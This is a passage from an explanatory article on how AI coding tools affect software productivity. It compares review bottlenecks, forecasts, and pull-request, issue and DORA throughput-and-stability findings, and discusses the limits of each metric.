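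The results fit that view, but they would also fit a less flattering one, that reviewers spend the extra time on faults that would never have affected users. Woodruff adds that bug reports don't measure outages, and that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. Some firms also went against the average. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as the number grew.

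Hiring would not quickly relieve the bottleneck either. In the revised data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Much of code review depends on technical or institutional knowledge, and Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can speed up manual decisions as long as these don't depend on such knowledge.

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year forecasts from a model like this are very uncertain. Woodruff worries that executives will see the larger number and push teams to approve changes faster. A team could do that by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by letting one model approve another's work, and a chart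 of approval times wouldn't show which it had done.

### What lines, pull requests and issues leave out

Engineers dislike lines of code as a measure because a shorter program is often better. An agent that copies a function instead of reusing it adds lines and leaves two places to fix the next bug. An engineer who deletes 500 unused lines improves the program but adds nothing to the count. Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at Jellyfish, which supplied the data, also considers lines of code a weak metric, although he presents figures on them in a talk published by AI Engineer.

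Pull requests are easy to split, and a count of them also includes work that reviewers have not accepted. An engineer who submits three poor changes still raises the count, even if reviewers send all three back.

Jellyfish has reported that full adoption of AI tools was associated with 113% more pull requests, far above Chen and Stratton's 23% or 35.7%. The figures differ partly because Jellyfish's describes companies where everyone uses AI, while Chen and Stratton include firms where only some engineers do. Jellyfish's figure is also a correlation, and some of the increase may have other causes, since companies that adopt AI fully may be growing faster or be better run.

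Jellyfish also reports, in *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, that cycle times fell between November 2025 and January 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that reviews slowed down. Cycle time usually includes writing the code as well as reviewing it, so it can fall even when reviews take longer.

Resolved issues are closer to what customers receive, because the code has to reach the live product. But an issue can be anything from a spelling mistake to a month's work, and each team decides how finely to divide its tasks. A resolved issue also doesn't show that anyone wanted the result. Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

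### DORA's findings on throughput and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals about how their teams deliver software. It distinguishes throughput (how quickly and how often a team releases changes) from stability (how rarely those releases fail or need urgent repairs). Its 2025 report linked greater use of AI to higher throughput but lower stability.

The higher throughput doesn't conflict with Chen and Stratton's results. A team that used to release a feature in one piece might now release it in five, which would raise its throughput without adding any features. The greater instability is harder to reconcile with their flat count of bug reports, but teams may be reversing failed releases within minutes, before anyone files a report. DORA relies on people's own answers and compares teams that use AI to different degrees, so its results don't show that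 AI caused the failures.

Faros AI's figures fall in between. They come from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams in June 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. Across whole organisations, DORA's measures did not improve.

According to *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*, DORA found that about 40% of teams combine high throughput with high stability. The post says these teams had built up their capacity to check code before AI increased the amount they wrote. That would fit Lopopolo's and Sumner's accounts of how much they relied on automatic checks. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether good checks made those teams fast and stable or whether well-run teams tend to have all three.
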